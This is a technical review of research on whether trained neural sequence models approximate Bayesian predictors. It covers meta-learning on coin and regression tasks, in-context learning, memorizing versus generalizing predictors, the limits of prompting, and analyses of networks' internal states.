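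The left-hand side is the average excess loss per token. With a thousand equally likely sources, the total excess is at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a thousand tokens, the average is at most about 0.01 bits per token.

The bound applies only when the prior covers a list of sources that each have positive probability. Under a uniform prior over all coin biases, any exact bias has probability zero, and the excess loss keeps growing, though slowly. The Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the coin is fair by about 3 bits after 100 evenly split tosses and about 6.3 bits after 10,000.

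Ortega and colleagues note that the forecasts converge to those of the true source with probability one, but the posterior need not converge to the true source. For example, two sources might differ only in the probabilities they give the first token. Later tokens provide no evidence about which is the true source, so the posterior stays split between them forever. This doesn't make the forecasts worse, because both sources give the same probabilities for every later token.

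### What the argument requires

The derivation identifies the best predictor, but a trained network might not match it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give two conditions for a match. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian forecasts, which they call realizability, and training must reach that setting.

Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose prediction at each step ignores earlier observations can't in general match the mixture, whatever its size, so realizability requires memory. For random coins, the best such a model can do is predict 1/2 every time. The same argument applies to models that use only a fixed number of recent tokens, although a longer window allows a better approximation.

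How much the memory must hold depends on the sources. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible histories, but the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a predictor needs to distinguish only eleven cases, from no heads to ten. Ortega and colleagues point out that without symmetries like this one, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The memory must also start every sequence in the same state. If it kept its state from the previous sequence, the network would begin with evidence about a different coin. If the starting state varied with the source, it could reveal the source. With a fixed starting state, the network can use only the prior to predict the first token, and only the prior and the preceding tokens to predict each later one.

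Finally, the inputs after training have to resemble the training data. The KL divergence weights each sequence by its probability under $P$, so training does not correct forecasts after an opening that never occurs. The network's forecasts there depend on how it generalizes. The same is true for sequences longer than any in training, even when they come from the same sources.

### Coins that change without notice

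A coin with a fixed bias is an easy case because counting heads and tails is enough. Genewein and colleagues tried a harder one, in which the coin's bias changes at unmarked points in the sequence, which they compared to unmarked changes of topic in a document. A Bayesian has to infer both the current bias and when it last changed. A sequence of 256 tosses can be divided into segments in $2^{255}$ ways, or about $6\times10^{76}$, and the ideal forecast averages over all the divisions that have positive prior probability.

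For some priors over the changes, algorithms can compute this average exactly, so Genewein and colleagues could compare the networks with an exact Bayesian predictor. One of these priors puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2. If there is a change, each half may change at its own midpoint, again with probability 1/2, and so on. This gives an average of four changes in 256 tosses. Under another prior, the chance of a change is 1/2 after the first toss of a segment, 1/4 after the second and 1/6 after the third, so a segment becomes less likely to end at the next toss as it gets longer.

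They trained transformers, recurrent networks and recurrent networks with extra memory, each from ten random initializations, and tested them on 10,000 new sequences. They scored each network by how much its total log loss exceeded that of a predictor that knows the bias at every toss. Under the second prior, every network from every initialization scored almost exactly the same as the exact Bayesian algorithm. Under the midpoint prior, the best run of each design came close to the optimum, except for the plain recurrent network, which did slightly worse. Some designs also trained less reliably than others under this prior.

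They also tested the networks trained under the second prior on segments whose lengths followed a different distribution. The exact algorithm for the second prior is no longer optimal on these segments, and the networks' losses stayed close to the algorithm's. This is better evidence of a learned prior than good prediction alone, since there would be no reason to expect a network using a general-purpose method for tracking a changing coin to have losses as high as those of a Bayesian with the wrong prior.

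These experiments show that ordinary training can find the Bayesian solution even when that solution is complicated. But each segment was a series of coin tosses, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They expect the result to hold for richer segments but call this speculative, because the Bayesian forecast needed for comparison is harder to compute for richer data.

### Every program as a source

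The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5 or with 29, because the formula $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 29 for $t = 1$ to $5$. Ortega and colleagues use this example to show that the data alone don't determine the forecast. Most people prefer 5 because it follows from a simpler rule, and a prior can express that preference.

Solomonoff induction, which dates from 1964, extends this idea by using as its sources all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program $N$ bits long has prior probability $2^{-N}$, so by the bound above, the total excess loss is at most $N$ bits. Suppose the program prints a fixed string of zeros and ones. Whenever the predictor gives the wrong bit the higher probability, the right bit has a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of loss. The predictor can therefore make at most $N$ such mistakes, even on an endless string.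 However, nobody can compute these forecasts, partly because some programs run forever without printing anything.

However, it is easy to sample from an approximate version of this prior by writing random programs and running them for a limited time. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Universal Predictors*, using a programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step, and tested them on 6,000 sequences.

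Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact Bayesian predictor to compare the networks with on this data. Instead, they took the program behind each sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and used its prior probability to set an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had a loss below this limit, even though they didn't have access to the programs. This doesn't show that they were close to ideal. The ideal predictor adds up the probabilities of every program that could have printed the sequence, so its loss is also below the limit, perhaps by much more.

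The same study includes a stricter test on simpler data, sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of the next bit depends on the bits just before it, and how many of them matter depends on their values. An exact Bayesian algorithm exists for such sources, and the largest transformer matched it. The largest LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, matched it or came very close. Smaller networks did worse even with tens of millions of training sequences, as one would expect if they lacked the capacity to represent the ideal predictor.

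### Does text have sources?

In all these experiments, someone chose the sources and sampled from them, but internet text wasn't produced this way. Part of the argument still holds without sources. Minimizing log loss on text pushes a model toward the distribution of the text, and conditioning that distribution on a prompt gives the best forecast of what follows. But calling this forecast a posterior predictive requires dividing the distribution into sources, and the text doesn't specify how to divide it.

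Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed dividing it by document. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) gave "Polish" as the most likely continuation.

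"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" assumes that each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual form of a short biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict a document well, a language model has to infer the document's concept. On this account, if the first two lines of a prompt each give a person's name and nationality, the same inference lets the language model work out that a nationality should follow the name in the third.

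The prompt is improbable under every concept, because in a biography an occupation follows "German", not another person's name. Xie and colleagues therefore had to show that the posterior still settles on the right concept. Each example supplies evidence for the right concept over a wrong one, and each unnatural jump between examples can supply a limited amount of misleading evidence. If the examples supply more evidence than the jumps can cancel, the odds of the wrong concept against the right one shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose that each example favors the right concept by 3 bits on average and each jump cancels at most 1 bit. Ten examples then shift the odds toward the right concept by about 20 bits, or a factor of roughly a million.

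By their theorem, the model's top answer becomes the best one given enough examples in the prompt, assuming that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. The theorem covers only the top answer, so it would also hold for a model whose probabilities were quite different from a Bayesian's, as long as both ranked the same answer first.

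Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. The networks answered more accurately as the number and length of the examples in the prompt increased. Extra examples didn't help when all the training documents came from a single concept. In-context learning didn't appear when the documents consisted of random transitions, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. An exact Bayesian predictor would also fail on absent concepts, because a concept with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability, but so would a network that had merely memorized five patterns. Genewein and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Xie and colleagues never compared their networks with an exact Bayesian predictor.

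One comparison in these results also shows that networks with almost the same average loss can differ greatly in accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM had losses of 1.33 and 1.35 on held-out documents. On prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%. Such prompts are so rare among the documents that performance on them has little effect on the average loss.

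The division into concepts is also not unique. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) notes that a finite set of hidden Markov models can be rewritten as a single larger one. For example, five concepts with ten hidden states each become one model with fifty states, one for each pairing of concept and state, and no transitions between concepts. This leaves the probabilities of all documents and the ideal forecasts unchanged. The predictor can then be described as inferring either which of five sources it faces or the current state of a single source. A claim that a language model infers "the source" of a text therefore depends partly on how we describe the text.

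### What in text rewards adaptation

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach and examines which features of text lead a network to learn from context at all. It starts from the observation that words come in bursts. For example, a surname that is rare in general may appear ten times in one article. Language also has a huge number of rare words, and many words whose meaning depends on context but stays fairly stable within a document.

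To control these features separately, they used images of handwritten characters in place of words. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the network to label. In bursty sequences, the character in the ninth image also appeared in three of the first eight. The test used two characters absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could only do better than chance by using the examples in the sequence.

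Transformers learned to infer labels from context when the training data contained many different characters and were bursty, meaning that the same character tended to recur within a sequence. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, and so did giving each character several possible labels but using only one of them in any sequence. When all characters were equally common, a network tended either to learn from context or to memorize labels in its weights. A single network could do both when some characters were much more common than others, with a skew close to that of word frequencies in natural languages.

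Genewein and his coauthors later cited this work as support for the idea that text is a meta-learning problem, but it only partly supports that idea. When each character has several labels, the label in use is a latent variable that even an ideal predictor must infer from the sequence, as in Ortega and colleagues' argument. In the basic experiment, however, each character kept the same label throughout training. A predictor that had memorized all the labels would gain little or nothing from the context, so reaching the lowest possible loss didn't require in-context learning. In-context learning appeared anyway, probably because memorizing many rare characters is slow and looking back at the examples is a shortcut. The Bayesian argument describes the end point of training, so it can't explain an ability that appears because training hasn't reached that point.

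Architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on the same data with the same number of parameters, and found no in-context learning in the recurrent networks. But LSTMs did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' documents. So even when the statistics of the data make adaptation useful for prediction, a given network may not learn it.

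### Meta-learning from a single stream

Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can happen when there is only one source and nobody resets the memory. A network with finitely many memory states that reads an endless stream must return to at least one of those states infinitely often. If we cut the stream at each return to that state, every piece begins with the memory in the same state, as it would after a reset.

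The process that generates the stream may be in a different state at the start of each piece. The network's memory is the same at the start of every piece, so it contains no information about which state that is. This unknown state plays the role of $\theta$, and a network that learns to predict the pieces well has to infer it from the first tokens of each piece. One long text could therefore act as many sources, even though nobody designed them.

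This shows that explicit sampling isn't necessary in principle, but the network could return to the same state extremely rarely. A memory of only 1,000 16-bit numbers has $2^{16000}$ possible states, far more than the number of tokens in any training run. The argument is more plausible if we count states as the same when they lead to nearly the same forecasts. Transformer training has a more direct equivalent of the reset, because each training passage begins with an empty context. The network then has to infer from the passage what kind of text it is reading. Ortega and colleagues warn that when meta-learning arises on its own, nobody controls what the network learns to infer.

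### Prompting as conditioning

If a trained network is Bayesian, a prompt can only move its posterior, which an experiment can check. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks on coins with uniformly random biases, then looked for a short prompt that would make them predict some target as well as possible. For a Bayesian network, a long enough run of tosses can concentrate the posterior on a single bias, such as 0.2. But the posterior after any run of tosses is a Beta distribution with one peak, so no prompt can produce the right posterior for a coin that is equally likely to have bias 0.2 or 0.8.

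Different priors lead to different forecasts. After seven heads and three tails, a predictor whose prior allows only those two coins puts almost all its probability on the second, and gives heads a probability of 0.80 on the next flip. A predictor with a uniform prior over the probability of heads gives 0.67.

Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 prompts of six tosses, as well as soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that an optimizer can adjust without having to match real tokens. No prompt made the networks optimal for the pair of coins, even when the soft prompts were lengthened to 25 vectors, but retraining the weights did. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors was enough, although no prompt of six real tosses was. The Bayesian account predicts the failure on the pair of coins. It doesn't fully explain the success of soft prompts, because they also greatly improved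 the forecasts of transformers with random weights, which had learned no prior.

In their 2025 paper, Genewein and colleagues apply Ortega and colleagues' argument to today's large models, which they describe as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown and very complex distribution of sources. They list several reasons why these models might not be Bayesian in practice: limited data, networks that can't express the ideal predictor, imperfect training, and prompts unlike the training text. They still expect models to get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

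That expectation is reasonable for the average over training text, because the excess loss is the KL divergence from the Bayesian ideal, and better training reduces it. It is much less certain for any particular kind of prompt. If one training passage in a million resembles a certain prompt, forecasts that are 10 bits worse than the ideal on those passages raise the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per passage. Training would therefore do little to correct them, and the model could be very close to the ideal on ordinary text but far from it on that prompt.

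## When do trained models depart from the Bayesian predictor?

An experimenter who knows the distribution a network trained on can compute the exact Bayesian forecast and check where the network's forecast differs. Several groups have done this with linear regression. Each training sequence has hidden weights $w$, which are the latent variable. Each example in the sequence pairs a list of numbers $x$ with a target $y$, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, sometimes with noise added. After some examples, the network receives a new $x$ and must predict its $y$. These networks output a single number and train on squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive, not the whole distribution.

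In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) tested a transformer on inputs that were lists of ten numbers, each number with its own weight. The first weight was 3 in half of the sequences and −3 in the other half, and the other nine were drawn from a normal distribution. The Bayesian predictor computes the best prediction for each case and averages the two in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The transformer's error matched the error of this average almost exactly at every prompt length. They also collected the transformer's predictions for 20 new inputs and solved for the weights that would produce them. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian estimates. They argue that a network therefore doesn't need a separate step for identifying the kind of task before solving it, since computing the weighted average does both at once.

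Every sequence in that experiment had freshly drawn weights. Networks can behave quite differently when training reuses a fixed list of weights.

### Few regression tasks and many

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) treated each set of eight weights as a task. They drew a fixed list of tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer on sequences of 16 noisy examples, with each sequence generated from one task on the list. They tested the transformer on listed tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

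They compared the transformer with two Bayesians that differ only in their priors. Later work calls them the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor gives equal prior probability to every task on the list and none to anything else. After $k$ examples it predicts with an average of the listed tasks, in which task $w_i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

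where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly soon drop out of the average. The generalizing predictor takes as its prior the whole normal distribution that the list came from. Its predictions are those of ridge regression, a standard method that picks the weights with the smallest squared error plus a penalty on large weights. It works equally well for tasks that aren't on the list.

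The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, so a network that fully minimized its loss would match it, however long the task list. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer did match it and, like the memorizing predictor, did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, it moved toward ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it predicted new tasks as well as ridge regression did, although its training loss measured accuracy only on the listed tasks. As a result, its loss on the listed tasks was higher than the memorizing predictor's.

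Too little training seems an unlikely explanation. The transformer trained on 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task when there were 32,768 tasks. When Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of data, the transformer became more like the memorizing predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change the threshold.

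Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had memorized only a blurred copy of the list. They blurred the memorizing predictor's prior by replacing each listed task with a small cloud of similar tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold also rose slowly with the number of weights per task, from roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. By contrast, for the memorizing predictor to do well on new tasks, its list would have to cover the space of possible tasks closely, and the length of such a list would grow exponentially with the number of weights.

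### Which prior should count?

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian. They are right if the prior is the frequency with which training draws each source, as it is in the derivation from expected loss. But ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian predictor, with a different prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not just whether it is.

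The network wasn't given the broad prior, but the list contains good evidence about it, since 32,768 draws from a normal distribution are enough to work out its shape. Raventós and colleagues also tried tasks drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Above the threshold, the transformer matched the Bayesian predictor for that distribution, so it had learned the distribution behind the list rather than falling back on ridge regression.

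*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) makes the more general point that a network's prior is implicit and depends on the architecture and training objective as well as the training data. This is plausible, but a prior chosen after seeing the network's outputs could fit almost any behavior, so testing the claim requires a rule that predicts which prior a network will have.

### Loss against complexity

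Wurgaft and colleagues propose such a rule. They studied regression, classification, and a task in which the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. In the urn task, the memorizing predictor averages over the urns in training, weighting each by its posterior probability. The generalizing predictor counts how often each color has been drawn and adds one to each count, as in the coin formula $(h+1)/(h+k+2)$.

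In all three settings, the networks mostly behaved like one of these predictors or something in between. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a competition between the two. They write the log odds in favor of memorizing as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity as the compressed size of the code and data that predictor needs. $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks because the memorizing predictor has to include the whole list of them, but $K_G$ doesn't.

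Early in training $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. As $N$ grows, the lower loss of the memorizing predictor counts for more and eventually wins. This would explain why Panwar and colleagues saw transformers generalize to a large set of tasks early in training and later forget how. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

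If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time. A longer list of tasks raises the complexity of memorizing. It also shrinks $\Delta L$, because a long enough list is hard to tell apart from the distribution it came from. With enough tasks, the switch might take longer than any feasible training run.

The rule has three adjustable constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to networks at some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then used the rule to predict the outputs at other combinations. On average, the rule accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and agreed with the classification networks 92% of the time. With so few constants to adjust, this is strong evidence for a regular tradeoff between loss and complexity.

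Raventós and colleagues found that above a threshold number of training tasks, the transformer only came closer to the generalizing predictor as training went on. But in their urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift toward memorizing even with many training tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold is only the number of tasks above which memorizing takes longer than anyone has trained.

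The formula is also limited in a less obvious way, because it mixes the two predictors' forecasts in proportions that depend on training and stay fixed within a prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would update those proportions with each new observation. Suppose the list contains two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the two predictors start with equal weight. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the evidence favors the generalizing predictor by about 8,500 to 1, because neither listed coin would be likely to produce that result. The Bayesian forecast for heads is then about 0.60, while fixed equal weights would give 0.70, the average of 0.60 and the memorizing predictor's 0.80. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from tasks in training, where the difference matters less, and they list prompts from new tasks as an important next step. So their evidence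 supports a Bayesian description of how training selects a predictor, but it doesn't establish that the network combines the predictors in a Bayesian way within a prompt.

### Two modes in one network

A network might also use both predictors, each for different prompts. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, regression, and Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. With more minor tasks, the transformers' forecasts shifted from the memorizing predictor's toward the generalizing predictor's.

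They then looked for separate mechanisms for main and new tasks inside transformers trained on many minor tasks. In the middle layers, they identified the directions in which activations differ from one main task to another, and removed the activations' component along those directions. With dice, this made the transformer worse on the main tasks than it was with no context, but removed only 12% of the improvement it got from context on new tasks. They also searched the perpendicular directions for those that matter for new tasks. Removing these eliminated 96% of the improvement from context on new tasks and 4% on the main ones. Removing the same number of random perpendicular directions had little effect on either. Regression and Markov chains gave similar results.

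A network can use largely separate parts of its activations for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so a close match with the Bayesian predictor on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how the network will handle unfamiliar ones.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the shift is caused by scarce data per task rather than limited capacity. The minor tasks share a fixed 10% of the data, so each one gets less as their number grows. When they held the amount of data per minor task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Making the transformer 16 times wider only delayed it. Their conclusion fits Wurgaft and colleagues' account, in which enough data makes a long list of tasks worth memorizing. It is harder to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more sequences per task pushed the transformer further from memorizing.

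### Prompts that no source would produce

The memorizing predictor can still give a forecast for new regression tasks, because noise in the data means that every listed task gives every set of examples a nonzero probability. In other settings, a prompt can have probability zero under every source. Suppose one source produces only lower-case English and another only upper-case French. Neither can produce a prompt in upper-case English, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. A network will still output a forecast, and a sensible forecast would continue in upper-case English.

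*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports that small transformers can combine familiar features in new ways even where the posterior is undefined. It also finds that on prompts outside the training distribution, transformers settle on a single source more slowly than a Bayesian predictor.

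A predictor that is slow to settle on one source can have an advantage when none of the sources is right. If a Bayesian believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, but it is actually 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.8 and the forecast stays near 0.8. A predictor that kept one third of its weight on 0.2 would correctly forecast 0.6. Statisticians sometimes get a similar effect deliberately by tempering, which weakens the influence of each observation on the posterior.

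Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behavior. The restriction to training data is essential, because a prior that also covered new combinations of case and language would give upper-case English a positive probability, and its posterior would be well defined. But that prior would need a separate justification, since it can't be derived from the frequencies in the training data. The regression experiments had an obvious candidate for the broad prior because their tasks came from a known distribution. For combinations of features, there may be many candidates, and they would give different forecasts.

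### Why no prompt yields two coins

A prompt can shift a posterior only in ways the prior allows. Genewein and colleagues found no prompt that made a network trained on coins of every bias act as an even mixture of biases 0.2 and 0.8, because the mixture needs a posterior with two peaks and a uniform prior never leads to more than one. To see why, take the logarithm of the posterior's density after $h$ heads and $k$ tails, which is a constant plus

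$$h\log\theta+k\log(1-\theta)$$

Both $\log\theta$ and $\log(1-\theta)$ curve downward everywhere, so any sum of them does too and has at most one peak. More tosses can't create a second peak, because each one only adds another of these terms. They also narrow the peak, whose variance after $n$ tosses is at most about $1/(4n)$.

The forecasts show the same problem. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 0.68 after one head. The untouched network, with its uniform prior, is close at first, giving 1/2 and then 0.67, but after ten heads in a row it gives 0.92 where the mixture gives 0.80. A prompt with unequal numbers of heads and tails moves the first forecast away from 1/2. A prompt with equal numbers keeps it at 1/2 but makes the network's later forecasts change too little. After a prompt of one head and one tail, a further head raises the forecast only to 0.60,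 compared with the mixture's 0.68.

The restriction doesn't apply to every prior. If the prior allows only coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, equal numbers of heads and tails leave the posterior evenly split between them. Genewein and colleagues also show that a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers all programs could be prompted to approximate any computable source, including mixtures. The prompt, which may have to be very long, would consist of longer and longer samples, each drawn afresh from the target. For the two-coin mixture, each sample would be a run of flips from one coin, with the coin picked again at random each time. This works because the prior includes sources that repeatedly restart. The limits of prompting a language model therefore depend on its prior, which nobody knows, and the failure with two coins doesn't show that a language model would fail at a similar request.

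Soft prompts, the tuned vectors that don't correspond to any token, don't fit this account well, because they also help untrained transformers, which have no learned prior. In Genewein and colleagues' experiments, soft prompts brought an untrained transformer close to the ideal forecasts both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of random bias. The vectors must have worked by using computations that a random transformer happens to perform. The forecasts quickly got worse beyond the 50 tosses used for tuning, and soft prompts did very little for an untrained LSTM. When a soft prompt improves a trained network, some of the improvement may come about in the same way, rather than from anything like conditioning on evidence.

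### Do better models depart less?

Genewein and colleagues expect networks to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but a small average loss can hide large errors on rare prompts. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large these errors can be. They consider a predictor whose expected total log loss is within $\eta$ bits of the Bayesian mixture's, and measure its squared error, added up over a whole sequence. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior probabilities, the predictor's error exceeds the Bayesian's by at most about $0.69\,\eta$. For a particular source with prior probability $w$, however, the bound on its error is a constant times

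$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term is the added loss from not knowing the source, which the exact Bayesian predictor also has. The second comes from imperfect training and can be very large for a rare source.

Li and Teng prove by construction that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. If an opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, replacing the 1,000 forecasts after it with 50/50 forecasts raises the average loss by at most 0.001 bits per sequence. But for a source that always begins with that opening, the altered predictor makes 1,000 useless forecasts in a row.

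These theorems show what a small average loss permits, but Li and Teng trained no networks to see how often such failures occur. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, so improvement on common sources may well carry over to rare ones, but the theorems show that the average loss can't establish this. They also suggest increasing the share of an important but rare family of sources in the training data. If that share rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the same shortfall of 0.001 bits contributes on the order of 0.1 to the bound instead of 1,000.

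As a network improves, it can also approach one Bayesian predictor while moving away from another. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more and had a lower fitted penalty on complexity. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that making their small transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed to generalize. In these experiments, departing from the predictor that the training loss favors made networks useful on new tasks. Greater capacity brought them closer to that predictor and made them worse at those tasks.

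It is hard to say whether language models end up memorizing their training tasks or generalizing beyond them. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, let alone count them. If text contains enough tasks, the memorizing and generalizing predictors would give nearly the same forecasts on most prompts, and minimizing the loss would do very little to move a model from one to the other. A large model could then keep generalizing however long it was trained, with a loss very close to the minimum.

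## What do a model's internal states encode?

A coin predictor can give the same forecast after two tosses as after a hundred, so its forecast doesn't show what it has stored. To find out, researchers have examined the internal states of networks trained on sources whose exact posteriors they can compute. A predictor with limited memory must usually store more than its current forecast, which gives them some idea of what to look for.

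Suppose a source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. A recurrent network that has identified its position in the cycle could therefore use one memory state for both values of the first bit without making its next prediction worse. But without the first bit, its best prediction for the third would be a probability of 1/2 for each value instead of certainty, which would add one bit of log loss per cycle.

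The same reasoning holds for any source. If two histories give different probabilities to some later run of tokens, a network that maps both to the same state will have a higher expected loss at some point in that run. The memory state of a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must therefore be a sufficient statistic for the entire future. This state doesn't have to be minimal, so a network with enough memory could also keep the whole history.

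The argument is weaker for transformers because they can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so they don't need to keep the summary in one place. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that the summary should be present at each position, possibly spread over several layers.

### The lattice of heads and tails

A coin predictor needs the counts of heads and tails, which we can draw as a grid. Each head moves the predictor one step along one axis, and each tail moves it one step along the other.

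To look for this grid, Ortega and colleagues recorded the memory states of their 20-cell recurrent network and plotted them along the two directions in which the states varied most. The plot closely resembled the theoretical grid, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

They compared the two by eye, without computing a score. They also warned that learned states often aren't minimal. For example, a network might represent head-then-tail and tail-then-head slightly differently and still give the right forecast after both. They added that training runs from different random starting weights can produce different sets of states.

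### Can one machine simulate the other?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, replaced the visual comparison with a measurement. They treated the trained network and the exact Bayesian predictor as two machines, each with a state that changes with every input. Let $g(x,s)$ be the next state of a machine in state $s$ that receives input $x$, and let $f(x,s)$ be its output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ satisfies

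$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

The first condition means that translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then translating it. The second means that a state and its translation produce the same output. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

They tested this on fourteen tasks. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice, or numbers drawn from normal or exponential distributions, under various priors. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payoffs to collect as much reward as possible. Each episode had 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task. The trained networks' forecasts and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian.

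To compare the states, they reduced the network's state (64 numbers in the prediction tasks, 512 in the bandits) to the few directions in which it varied most, keeping as many directions as the Bayesian's summary had numbers. They then trained a second small network on 500 episodes to translate one machine's states into the other's, and tested it on another 500. They measured how close the translated states were to the real ones, and how much the output changed when the other machine continued from the translated state.

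The Bayesian simulated the trained networks very well on both scores. When the networks simulated the Bayesian, the states often matched but the outputs did not. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep distinctions that the Bayesian drops. After heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads, the Bayesian is in the same state, with two heads and one tail, but a network may be in two different states. Translating from the network to the Bayesian is easy, since both states can map to the same counts. In reverse, one pair of counts would have to map to two states, so a translator trained to minimize squared error would output a point between them, which the network might never reach on its own.

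The procedure may also contribute to this failure. When Mikulik and colleagues put a translated state into the network, they set all the directions they hadn't kept to their average values. Those directions carried little of the variance, but the network might still use them.

A more serious problem is that untrained networks often scored about as well as trained ones on the similarity of states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random recurrent network gives almost every history a distinct state that preserves all the inputs, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. Reducing the state to a few directions doesn't distinguish trained from untrained networks either. For coins with a uniform prior, two directions captured 98% of the variance in the state before training and 94% after.

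Similar states alone are therefore weak evidence of what training has done. Mikulik and colleagues treat the machines as equivalent only if their outputs also match, and a network's outputs become Bayesian only after training.

### Reading the residual stream

In a transformer, researchers usually look at the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer at each token position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

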